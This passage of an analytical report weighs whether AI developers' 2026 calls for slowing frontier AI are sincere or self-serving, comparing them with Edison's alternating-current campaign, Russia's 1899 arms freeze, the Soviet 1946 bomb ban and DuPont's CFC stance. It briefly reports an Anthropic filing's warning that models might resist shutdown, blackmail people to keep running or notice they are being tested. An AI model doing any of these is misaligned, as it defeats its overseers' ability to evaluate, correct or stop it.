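Amodei also asked for things that an incumbent seeking protection would normally avoid. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposes any weakening of liability for harm, so complying with the new law wouldn't protect a company from being sued. A developer that mainly wanted cheap and predictable regulation would have asked for one national rule and protection from lawsuits.

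Le Pogam's point about officials is harder to answer. An agency that can block training could favour a company or punish one for political reasons. Courts, published criteria and independent evaluators would limit that danger, but someone would still have to decide when a risk is unacceptable. The proposal is therefore open to abuse even if Anthropic does not intend to abuse it.

### The share listing and the savings

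Some readers thought the September essay was a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's share listing, for which the company had already filed confidential papers with the regulator. A chief executive who says his product may soon build its own successors is also telling investors that it is extraordinarily valuable. Talk of caution might reassure them about lawsuits, and industry-wide limits would make a rival less likely to overtake the company they had just bought into.

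But the essay could also have put investors off, because Anthropic was asking them to fund rapid growth while its chief executive argued for slower progress. Outlook India called this a tension that the industry hadn't resolved. The later statement fits the accusation less well, because Anthropic announced the delay too late to attract buyers to its share sale. It had listed its shares eleven days earlier, on 19 November, and raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record.

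Anthropic's leaders still stood to gain from a higher share price, and the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The essay may not have caused the rise, since newly listed shares can move sharply for many reasons. If it did, the delay is a poor costly signal, because a company that cared nothing about safety would also delay if doing so made its shareholders richer.

Albergotti offered a different commercial explanation: pacing was more about business models than AI models. Each generation of models costs more to train, and if only one company stops spending, it risks losing customers to one that doesn't. A common limit would let all of them save money at once. They would therefore have a reason to ask for a slowdown even if AI were harmless.

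Anthropic's conduct in November doesn't show whether saving money is its main reason. It moved expensive staff to other work instead of dismissing them, and spent money on restricted computing clusters and on fixing more than 18,000 security issues. As a listed company, it now has to publish regular accounts, so outsiders will be able to see whether its spending falls. If spending on safety and security rises by about as much as spending on capabilities falls, saving money can't be the main reason.

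### Marking their own homework

Critics of self-regulation say that companies which set their own rules will make promises they find acceptable and drop them when they become inconvenient. Anthropic did something like this in February, when it gave up its pledge to pause. The White House accord has the same weakness, since no one can enforce it.

Amodei accepts much of this. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He also presented Anthropic's measures as first steps towards a law. OpenAI raised the related complaint that it was making consequential safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals had comparable standards.

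A law might not solve the problem. Mowshowitz supports requiring risk reports but doubts that anyone could specify a report that an unwilling company couldn't easily game. He points out that Anthropic wrote a document to comply with California's AI law that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which suggests that a company may give the state one account of its safety work and rely on another itself. If he is right, a law could burden newcomers, as Le Pogam fears, while doing little to restrain the leading developers.

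### China's objection

The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the September proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". On this view, the American companies want to agree among themselves on a pace of development and then present it to China as a safety standard, while American export controls keep the best chips from China.

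Amodei can't easily deny that he wants China to stay behind. He wrote in November that the United States should seek cooperation with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He would reply that the danger is still real, and that a slowdown by democratic countries alone is safe only while they have a lead. He estimates that lead at six to twelve months, which limits how long such a slowdown could safely last.

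Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks this does not go far enough. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Because that is much longer than the American lead, Lifland thinks it would probably require a deal with China. He favors pausing research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer of a deal is serious. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

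Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. If he would still refuse, fear of China can't be his reason. It would have to be his confidence that AI can be built safely, AI's benefits, or Anthropic's interest in continuing to sell it.

### Whether the requests followed the ranking

If Anthropic used safety claims to catch up, it should have called for restraint most strongly when it was behind.

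| Date | Anthropic's position | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Behind OpenAI, whose GPT-4 led | No pause, which Amodei says made little sense then |
| June 2026 | Near the front, and first by one point in July | A globally coordinated way to pause |
| September 2026 | Tied with OpenAI for first | Evaluators in every company, then agreed limits |
| November 2026 | Probably first overall but behind Google on coding | A federal law with power to block training |

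The 2026 calls reverse the pattern of developers making safety claims when they are behind. Amodei says a slowdown in 2023 would have given developers extra time they had no good use for, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He gave this explanation three years later, when it suited him, but it is plausible.

The record is easier to reconcile with a front-runner protecting its lead. Even so, Anthropic didn't ask for a freeze, which would have protected its lead best, and in November it explicitly opposed one. By the time its request became stricter, METR had measured how much faster Anthropic was moving, and Anthropic had concluded that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Either development could explain the change, though it might also look like a reaction to being overtaken, since Google had briefly taken first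 place on the Intelligence Index in late October.

The speed limit would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals. It would bind Google because, as Constantin noted, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for Gemini's progress the day before. Outsiders can't tell which of them would lose more, because they don't know how much each gains from its newest internal model.

Amodei's motives are harder to separate because, under his theory, keeping Anthropic ahead is a way to make AI safer. He believes that Anthropic can lead a "race to the top", in which careful practices spread because they attract staff and customers, and he admits that this works better when Anthropic is in first place. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that those companies then nearly always take more interest in it. This is some evidence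 that a reputation for safety helps with hiring, though Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise the practice because they want the job.

Google's behaviour fits the suspicion about trailing developers somewhat better. Hassabis supported pacing in September, when Google was behind and hadn't yet released its new flagship. Between mid-October and 18 November, Google released four Gemini 4 models, and the last took first place on the coding index. But Google must have planned those releases well before September, and Hassabis's support was too general to have slowed anyone.

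Other companies that could gain from a slowdown argued against one. In September, when Meta trailed Anthropic on the public rankings, Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. In August he had urged the government to lower barriers to open models, according to the Hindustan Times. Like a slowdown, openness can help a trailing developer, because it draws outside programmers to the developer's models and makes it harder for the leader to charge for similar ones.

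Chip makers such as Nvidia sell more chips when AI developers race, whoever is ahead. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and that developers should work in the open if they wanted it to be safe. His reassurance deserves the same skepticism about self-interest as Amodei's warnings.

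## Safety arguments by trailing parties in earlier races

Outsiders rarely see what the heads of AI companies write about their rivals in private, unless a lawsuit makes it public, as Musk's did. For some older races, historians can compare public warnings with the private letters behind them. In three of those races, a party that was losing ground argued for safety or restraint: Thomas Edison against alternating current, Russia before the 1899 Hague peace conference, and the Soviet Union in 1946. The chemical company DuPont, by contrast, backed limits on ozone-depleting chemicals when it was their largest producer. These four cases were chosen because they are well documented, so they can't show how often trailing parties make such claims or how often the claims succeed.

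### Edison and the 300-volt limit

Edison's companies supplied electric light using direct current, which flows one way, at about 110 volts. Customers had to live within about a mile of the power station. From 1886 George Westinghouse sold alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. A transformer can raise the voltage of alternating current for transmission and lower it again at the house, so one station could serve a much larger area.

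Whether Edison was behind depended on the measure. At the end of 1887, his companies had 121 power stations and Westinghouse had 68. But according to *Harold P. Brown and the Executioner's Current* (Hughes, 1958), Westinghouse claimed to have taken orders for 48,000 lights in October 1888 alone, while Edison's company reported selling 44,000 in a year.

Edison's company was already warning the public with a pamphlet that reprinted reports of horrific deaths from high-voltage alternating current, according to The Henry Ford's *A Warning from the Edison Electric Light Company*. In June 1888 Harold Brown, an engineer with no known connection to Edison, asked New York's Board of Electrical Control to limit alternating current to 300 volts.

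The limit would have removed most of Westinghouse's advantage. For a given amount of power, the energy lost in a wire is proportional to its resistance divided by the square of the voltage, so a company that cut its voltage from 1,000 to 300 would need about eleven times as much copper to keep its losses the same. Edison's network never exceeded 220 volts, so the rule would have cost him nothing. It was clearly meant to raise rivals' costs, with the threshold set just above the voltage of its sponsor's own product.

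High-voltage wires were a real danger in New York. They hung in tangles over the streets, often with rotting insulation, and killed linemen and passers-by. Later research confirmed that alternating current is more likely than direct current of the same voltage to disrupt the heart. Franklin Pope, an engineer who had argued for alternating current, died from it in an accident in 1895.

But Brown exaggerated. Hughes notes that he blamed alternating current for thirty deaths, while Westinghouse's investigators found only one that it might have caused. High-voltage direct current could also kill. An Edison laboratory notebook, Kennelly's *Technical Note, Arthur Edwin Kennelly, July 6th, 1888*, records that a fox terrier died after several shocks of direct current at about 1,400 volts. In his public demonstrations that summer, Brown used no more than 1,000 volts of direct current. A dog survived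 that voltage and was then killed by 330 volts of alternating current.

Brown's private letters show that he and Edison's company were working together. On 4 August 1888, the day after he killed more dogs in public, he told Edison's assistant Arthur Kennelly that the demonstration was certain to produce a law with a 300-volt limit, and that it was "just as well" no Edison man had attended (*Letter from Harold P Brown to Arthur Edwin Kennelly, August 4th, 1888*). He wanted the bill for a voltmeter sent to Frank Hastings, the treasurer of Edison's company.

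New York was then choosing a current for its new electric chair. Hastings arranged for experts to kill a horse with alternating current at Edison's laboratory, a test he called "of very great importance" (*Letter from Frank Seymour Hastings to Arthur Edwin Kennelly, November 26th, 1888*). Brown was delighted with the results. He wrote that if the state executed people with alternating current, it would make "my fight against its use for house lighting a much easier one" (*Letter from Harold P Brown to Arthur Edwin Kennelly, December 6th, 1888*).

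In August 1889 the *New York Sun* printed 45 letters stolen from Brown's office. Brown offered a $500 reward for the thief's conviction, which supports the letters' authenticity. A transcript filed under Hastings' *Letter from Frank Seymour Hastings to Harold P Brown, February 19th, 1889* includes several of them. Hastings had asked Brown to send a pamphlet to every Missouri official on a list. Brown had asked Edison for a testimonial, if he could "conscientiously" give one, to help persuade Scranton, Pennsylvania, to adopt the 300-volt limit. Edison had sent it.

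Brown also wanted $5,000 to buy Westinghouse generators for the executions and use one in a public test of efficiency. He told Edison the test would "head off investors". The test would not have measured safety, so this part of the campaign was plainly commercial. Thomson-Houston, which also sold alternating current, helped with the scheme. Its chief inventor, Elihu Thomson, had taken the danger more seriously, advising against selling alternating current until he found a protective device for the transformer.

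Edison's associates also used warnings to compete for contracts. In March 1889, when the Senate was about to reconsider who should light the Capitol, Uriah Painter asked the president of Edison's company to send the committee's chairman an old letter about the danger of alternating current. In the same message, Painter complained that a rival group had blocked the Edison contract (*Letter from Uriah Hunt Painter to Edward Hibberd Johnson, March 30th, 1889*).

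It is harder to say what Edison believed. Biographers often quote his prediction that Westinghouse would kill a customer within six months, but Today in Science History could trace the wording back only to a book from 1965. If he did make the prediction in November 1886, as is supposed, he had fears about safety before the campaign began. His notes from that month, as summarised in the archive's entry for Edison's *Letter from Thomas Alva Edison to Edward Hibberd Johnson, November 1886*, are about wasted energy. He thought an alternating system could be at most 70% efficient.

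Edison wrote his best-known public warning at a magazine editor's request. On 11 October 1889 a lineman named John Feeks died in the wires above a Manhattan street while thousands watched. Three days later the editor asked Edison for an article and wanted it quickly, before the public forgot the death (Bryce, in *Telegram from Lloyd Stephens Bryce to Thomas Alva Edison, October 14th, 1889*).

In the article, reproduced in Tesla Universe's *The Dangers of Electric Lighting*, Edison proposed limiting direct current to 600 or 700 volts, with inspectors like those who checked steam boilers. He couldn't name a safe voltage for alternating current and wanted to prohibit it entirely. He disclosed that his company owned the patents for a complete alternating current system, and wrote that he had protested against the purchase and kept the system off the market. His refusal to sell something customers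 wanted is fairly good evidence that he believed his own warning, though pride in direct current would also explain it. Essig (2024), in *Edison and the Electric Chair*, judges that his support for electrical execution was measured but genuine, and notes that he never directly explained why he helped ensure the state used Westinghouse's machines.

The campaign failed, though bills to limit alternating current came close to passing in Ohio and Virginia. Hughes reports that opponents of the Virginia bill pointed out that only two of the fourteen towns with electricity bought it from Edison's system. After Feeks's death, New York cut down dangerous overhead lines and moved wires underground, which Edison had told the public would not work. Edison was already losing control of his company, which began developing alternating-current equipment in 1890. Two years later it merged with Thomson-Houston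 to form General Electric, which sold both alternating-current and direct-current systems.

### Russia and the guns it couldn't afford

In early 1898 Russia had just spent heavily on new infantry rifles and faced another large bill. France and Germany had field guns that fired much faster than Russia's, and Austria-Hungary, a likely enemy, was planning to buy some. Aleksei Kuropatkin, the Russian war minister, suggested that Russia and Austria-Hungary agree not to introduce such guns for ten years.

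Sergei Witte, the finance minister, wrote in his memoirs that he had opposed approaching Austria alone because it would reveal how short of money Russia was. He preferred a proposal to every country. Witte liked to put himself at the centre of events, but Kuropatkin's diary and government papers published in the 1930s also trace the idea to the cost of the guns.

On 24 August 1898 Russia's foreign minister, Mikhail Muravyov, gave foreign diplomats in St Petersburg an appeal for a peace conference in the name of Tsar Nicholas II. Without mentioning Austria's artillery, the appeal warned that the growth of armaments was crushing Europe's economies and would cause the catastrophe it was supposed to prevent.

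The Russian ministers' warning about the arms race was largely right, even though they arrived at it by thinking about Russia's budget. In 1914 the great powers went to war with the weapons they had been accumulating, and artillery caused most of the deaths in battle.

The tsar's motives may have been better than his ministers'. He seems to have taken the idea of peace seriously, and may have been influenced by Jan Bloch, a railway financier who predicted that a modern war would end in stalemate and ruin. But Russia wanted relief in Europe while it expanded in Asia, and in the same year Nicholas approved about 90 million roubles of extra spending on warships, mainly for the Far East.

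The conference opened in May 1899 with 26 countries. Russia proposed that they keep their armies, apart from colonial troops, at their current size for five years and freeze their military budgets. This would have bound Russia too, but it would also have spared it an expense that richer countries could afford. Germany's military delegate replied that his country wasn't overburdened by taxes. He added that a limit on troops wouldn't cover other sources of strength, such as railways, which Russia was building.

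The delegates agreed only that limiting military spending would be desirable. Russia adopted a fast-firing gun in 1900 and a better one in 1902, while Austria-Hungary had no comparable gun in service until about 1907. That delay had more to do with Austria-Hungary's budget disputes than with the conference, so there is no good evidence that the Russian appeal slowed its rival.

The conference still produced rules on the treatment of prisoners and created the Permanent Court of Arbitration. It also set up a procedure for investigating international incidents. In 1904, Russian warships in the North Sea mistook British fishing boats for Japanese torpedo boats and fired on them. Under this procedure, the two governments sent the dispute to a commission of inquiry instead of going to war.

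### The Soviet proposal to ban the bomb

In the summer of 1946, the United States had about nine atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none. On 14 June the American government presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, with inspections and punishments that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was in place.

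Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order. Every country would promise not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy any it had within three months of the treaty taking effect. The proposal did not include international inspectors. Countries would pass laws to punish their own violators, and the Soviet Union would keep its veto in the Security Council.

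Less than a year after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the danger of atomic weapons was plainly real. But the proposed ban would have required the United States to destroy bombs that everyone knew about, while the Soviet Union would have had to stop a secret programme in a closed country, where no one could have checked whether it had.

The Soviet atomic bomb programme was large. In August 1945 Stalin put Lavrenty Beria, his secret police chief, in charge of a special committee to build the bomb. According to notes by the physicist Igor Kurchatov, Stalin told him in January 1946 to work on a grand scale and promised ample resources. Soviet spies had already supplied a detailed description of the American design.

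These records show that the Soviet government was racing while it asked for a ban. They don't prove that it would have cheated, because a country can build a weapon while it tries to negotiate a ban on it. Stalin left little evidence of how he expected the proposal to end. The proposal looks insincere because it included no inspections. A government that feared American bombs and meant to keep its own promise had good reason to want inspectors in the United States. But the Soviet government may have feared inspectors at home even more than American bombs. In 1947 it offered limited inspections of declared facilities, which would have left secret ones uninspected.

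Soviet officials suspected, with some reason, that the American plan also served American interests. During the transition only the United States would have had bombs, and even if it later destroyed them, its scientists would still have known how to make more. Both countries described the same danger accurately, but the United States proposed controls that would protect its lead for a while, and the Soviet Union, which was behind, proposed a ban that would remove that lead at once.

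Neither plan took effect. The proposal to ban the bomb didn't slow the Americans, whose stockpile grew to about 170 bombs by the middle of 1949. Soviet scientists caught up by copying the American design, backed by an enormous industrial effort, and tested their first bomb that August.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

In the 1980s DuPont made roughly a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. DuPont questioned the evidence, but promised in 1975 newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they threatened health by damaging the ozone layer.

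DuPont began to look for substitutes for CFCs, but cut back that research around 1980, when new American regulation seemed less likely and the substitutes looked too expensive to sell. In September 1986, a year after British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, the company publicly supported an international limit on CFCs.

Historians disagree about how much this decision owed to a lead in substitutes. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont saw an opportunity because ordinary CFCs had become a low-profit business and a ban would create a market for more expensive chemicals that it was well placed to make. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* that European producers suspected this at the time, but he thought they were wrong. Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003)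 also gives the supposed lead much less weight, because American companies had largely shelved their work on substitutes and resumed it in earnest only as regulation approached.

DuPont had a commercial reason to support a treaty even without a lead. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, while European companies continued to supply theirs. A later lawsuit had forced the American government to consider further rules. If DuPont expected to face limits at home anyway, it was better off with limits that also bound its foreign competitors.

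The company's later behaviour suggests that evidence also mattered. In September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC use in industrial countries by the end of the century. Early in March 1988 DuPont refused a request from three American senators to stop producing CFCs altogether. Later that month, after an international panel led by NASA reported that ozone was declining well beyond Antarctica, DuPont announced that it would phase them out. Its commercial position can't have changed much in three weeks. But CFCs made up only about 2% of its sales, so it could keep its promise more cheaply than a company that depended on them.

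Governments tightened the treaty, and industrial countries ended nearly all CFC production by 1996. A United Nations assessment in 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. DuPont profited from selling substitutes, some of which were powerful greenhouse gases that governments later limited too.

### Comparing the cases with AI

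In all four cases the danger was real, even though someone stood to gain from pointing it out. Those who raised it mostly distorted the remedy. Edison's side exaggerated the death toll, but its more serious error was telling the public that only lower voltages, not buried wires, would help. The Soviet Union was right about the danger of the bomb, but its proposed ban left out the inspections that would have made it trustworthy.

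| Proposal | What it required of its sponsor | What it required of rivals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300-volt limit, 1888 | Nothing | About eleven times as much copper, or shorter lines | New York rejected it |
| Russian freeze, 1899 | No larger army for five years | The same | The conference rejected it |
| Soviet ban, 1946 | To stop a secret programme, without inspection | To destroy its bombs within three months | The United States rejected it |
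| Limits on CFCs, from 1986 | Lower production | The same | Governments adopted stricter limits than DuPont first sought |

None of the three trailing parties measurably slowed its rival. Their audiences could easily see who would gain, and the rivals were strong enough to refuse or fight back. Westinghouse, for example, answered the tests at Edison's laboratory by warning that such reports injured "very extensive vested interests" as well as the public (Westinghouse, in *Letter from George Westinghouse, Jr. to New York Post, December 10th, 1888*). Russia's proposed freeze would have bound everyone, but that wasn't enough to get it adopted.

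Self-interested proposals could lead to good results, as they did with the treaty on CFCs and, on a smaller scale, the procedures created at The Hague. In both cases, other governments changed the sponsor's original proposal. A legislature can likewise amend a self-serving proposal from an AI developer, for instance by lowering a threshold that exempts the developer's own models.

The comparison with AI has limits. Electricity killed people in public, and scientists could measure the loss of ozone, whereas experts still disagree about whether AI could cause the worst disasters developers describe. The Soviet Union took three years to build an atomic bomb after proposing to ban such weapons, while the leading AI model often changes within weeks. Unlike AI models, dynamos and refrigerants didn't help design their successors, so a delay of a few months didn't carry the same risk of falling permanently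 behind.

Edison could also frighten people about alternating current without casting doubt on his own product, because he sold direct current. AI developers mostly lack this option. A trailing developer trains the same kind of system as the front-runner, so when it tells customers and legislators that such systems are dangerous, it invites them to distrust its own.

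## How to recognise strategic safety claims in public statements

Historians can judge Edison's campaign against alternating current partly because somebody stole Harold Brown's letters. Outsiders judging AI developers mostly have essays, posts, letters to legislators and filings for investors. They can use these to work out who would bear the burden of a proposal and whether a company tells every audience the same thing, but they can seldom tell why the company spoke.

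### What researchers have found in developers' language

No published study appears to have compared what developers say about safety when they are ahead with what they say when they are behind, though some have examined narrower questions.

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo found in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) that yearly uses of "safe" and related words on OpenAI's website rose from 64 to 687 between 2022 and 2024. They searched 424 web articles and 180 research publications from 2015 to 2025 for keywords, then read the passages about ethics. At least two researchers discussed each unclear case, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed. During this rise, GPT-4 held and then lost first place on Epoch AI's index. But the yearly counts aren't adjusted for how much OpenAI published, so it may simply have posted more.

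The same study found some form of the word "ethics" in 17.2% of the publications, which are mostly for academics, but in only 3.8% of the web articles. Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI uses the language of ethics mainly with academic readers and talks to the public about safety. Part of the gap may come from length, since a long paper is more likely to include any given word. Keyword counts can also mislead when a word has a technical meaning. "Policy" peaked on the website in 2017 because, in one branch of machine learning, a policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions.

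In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) coded each sentence of 14 texts by seven AI executives and investors, including Altman and Amodei. In 13 of the texts, the writer admitted a risk and then moved on to something favourable to technology, such as a technical fix. The other text, by the investor Marc Andreessen, admitted no risk. Pérez-Urbina coded the texts alone, so there is no measure of agreement between coders.

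The scoring makes this pattern hard to interpret. Admitting a risk subtracts one point from a writer's score for faith in technology, while proposing a technical solution adds two. An executive who warns that models may deceive people and proposes better ways to inspect them is therefore scored as a technology enthusiast. Five of the seven writers scored as more enthusiastic over time, and Altman's two texts, both from 2024, received very different scores. Pérez-Urbina cautions that such differences may reflect the audience and the occasion rather than a change of belief.

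Barkett (2026) argues in *The Compulsory Imaginary* that OpenAI and Anthropic describe the future in much the same way, even though competition gives each a reason to stand out. The style of a warning may therefore reveal little about whether the speaker is ahead or behind in the race.

Submissions to government consultations are more useful than essays because companies use them to make specific requests. In early 2025 the White House received 10,068 comments on its planned AI strategy, which Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka analysed in *The People Have Spoken* (2025). They read 45 closely and used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to sort the whole set by outlook, using labels such as "accelerationist" and "safety advocate". Frontier developers and internet platforms tended to be accelerationist. Hardly anyone in the industry argued mainly for safety, and Anthropic was the main exception.

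In an initial check, a second model, GPT-4 Turbo, chose the same outlook about 85% of the time, though both models could make the same mistake. The instructions also let the model use the filename, which might contain the submitter's name, so it could have labelled Anthropic a safety advocate partly because of the company's reputation. The researchers read 45 of the comments, including Anthropic's, which makes that finding more reliable.

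An agreement rate also means little without knowing how often coders would agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two coders sort statements into calls for restraint and everything else, and agree on 85% of them. If each labels half of the statements as calls, they would agree on 50% by chance, so κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is a respectable 0.7. If each labels only a tenth as calls, chance agreement rises to 82% and κ falls to 0.17, which makes the coding nearly worthless. Calls for restraint are rare, so a study of them could easily report a high agreement rate even though its coding is unreliable.

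### Talk of a race

Developers also make claims about danger from rivals, usually China. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) argued that the language of a race carries its own risks, such as encouraging people to cut corners. It is a short conceptual paper and has no set of coded texts. *RheFrameDetect* (Ghosh and Loustaunau, 2021) later presented software that finds race language in documents and single paragraphs, so that analysts could track whether companies and governments were becoming more competitive in tone.

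OpenAI's comments on the 2025 strategy mention China more than 30 times and bring it into every proposal, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The article draws on research that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. It also recounts that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started a huge project to build AGI, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. (Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links to Anthropic.)

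A developer can cite danger to argue for speed as well as for restraint. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because he gains from them should similarly discount claims that America will lose to China unless it builds more data centres. OpenAI would gain from those data centres whether or not China was close to catching up.

### Two laws that would have bound developers

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told American senators that the government should license powerful models. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote a letter opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of very expensive models test them for catastrophic risks and follow a written safety plan. OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal and that this bill might drive engineers out of the state. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, which the legislature passed that year.

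Anthropic first asked legislators to make California's SB 1047 rely more on lawsuits after a disaster and less on oversight in advance. After they adopted many of the changes it had requested, Anthropic told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain. Musk wrote that California should probably pass the bill, but Newsom vetoed it.

Musk's support for the bill is better evidence of sincerity than his signature on the pause letter, because xAI was by then training models large enough for the bill to cover, though his support was only a post on social media. Andreessen's investment firm paid for a website opposing the bill. According to Transformer, the website carried a warning to Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

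OpenAI's general and specific requests differed in a similar way over the European Union's AI Act. In 2022 the company told European officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, as *Time* reported the following June. By then Altman was travelling the world asking for regulation. He had also said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, but withdrew the remark within days. In late 2023 the French developer Mistral, which was well behind OpenAI, argued that the Act should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying models.

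OpenAI's two positions can be reconciled, because Altman's public warnings were mainly about systems much more powerful than GPT-3, while the strict rules would have applied to products already on sale. But readers learn almost nothing from a company's call for regulation until the company names a rule. Mistral's conduct also shows that a trailing developer may see a safety law as an obstacle to catching up rather than a way to hold back the leader.

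### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic published the prospectus for its share listing in late October 2026, between Amodei's two essays on pacing. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also wrote that models might resist shutdown or blackmail people to keep running, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

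The warnings in the prospectus are broadly the ones Amodei makes in public, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. American investors can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus, but are unlikely to sue one for listing too many, so lawyers include every danger they can think of. Anthropic therefore risked much more by giving false reassurance than by exaggerating a warning.

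A company's statements to investors about its own plans are more revealing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz read the prospectus as ruling out any pacing by Anthropic alone, except for admitting outside evaluators. He also took it to mean that the company's main plan was to use AI to improve AI, and that it expected to lose to its rivals otherwise. Five weeks later, Amodei asked for a law to restrain the use of AI to improve AI.

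These positions are compatible, since a company that keeps racing may still want a common rule. Mowshowitz thought the November delay went slightly further than investors had reason to expect. But he found that the prospectus played down the danger, mentioning extinction only briefly and treating control of AI as a fairly ordinary problem. Someone who had read only Amodei's essays would have expected more alarm.

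Anthropic's confidential draft prospectus called safety work "resource-intensive" but gave no figure for spending on it, according to the Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Anthropic separately disclosed that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety. It also admitted to investors that it can't fully assess its models, because they may realise they're being tested. That admission concerns its own product, so it could put off customers in a way that a general warning about AI wouldn't.

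Researchers could compare filings and essays systematically. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) analysed 444 sentences about AI risk from American companies' annual reports, including those of the ten largest listed technology firms. Applying the same coding to each developer's essays from the same year as its filings would show which dangers it mentions to only one audience.

### The draft bill of October 2026

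On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been privately showing members of Congress a draft bill on frontier AI. Anthropic confirmed this the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish the results and submit to independent evaluation. It would also let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to block a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.

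Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) criticised the bill's threshold as too high, although the number of casualties it requires is far below the thousands in OpenAI's own definition of severe harm. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, which leaves out harms such as fraud. The requirement that the risk be "imminent" may be harder to meet. In September Amodei had warned that a swarm of agents might take over the internet in 6 to 12 months, and a judge might not consider that imminent.

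The draft would also have overridden some state laws, including California's. Anthropic had written in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Whether the company contradicted itself therefore depends on whether its draft would have been a strong federal law.

Anthropic's draft can be compared with a bill already before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in July. The act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development work if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than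 the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns and on the power to write detailed rules. He thought the draft was better on auditors' access to information.

In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic feared a government that might enforce rules against it more than one that couldn't enforce them against anybody. Bullock, whom he quotes, had a more charitable explanation, which was that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse emergency powers. Anthropic had reason to worry about this, because in 2026 the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon and made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Fear of abuse and plain self-interest would both have led Anthropic to write a weak shutdown clause, so we can't infer its motive from the clause.

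Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft turned the company's June proposals into legal language and didn't contain everything the company wanted. He said Amodei's ideas on pacing were too new to include, and he promised to revise the section on state laws. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz found the answer better than a defence of the original but still unacceptable.

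Six weeks after the leak, Amodei publicly asked for a law that would let states set stricter rules and let regulators block training. Anthropic may have changed its mind under criticism, or it may have wanted this all along and thought Congress would pass only something weaker. Or it may ask for more in public because it doesn't expect to get it. The next bill text it gives Congress should help show which explanation is right, since a company that means what it writes in essays would include the limits on training in the bill.

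In UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok defends the main target of the industry's critics by arguing that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly behind closed doors, while the argument over AI is taking place in public. The draft bill fits this argument poorly, because it was private until somebody leaked it. Mother Jones also reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The company's private requests may therefore matter as much as its essays.

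### Six tests

Six questions can help a reader decide how far to trust a safety claim, but the answers cannot prove whether the speaker is sincere.

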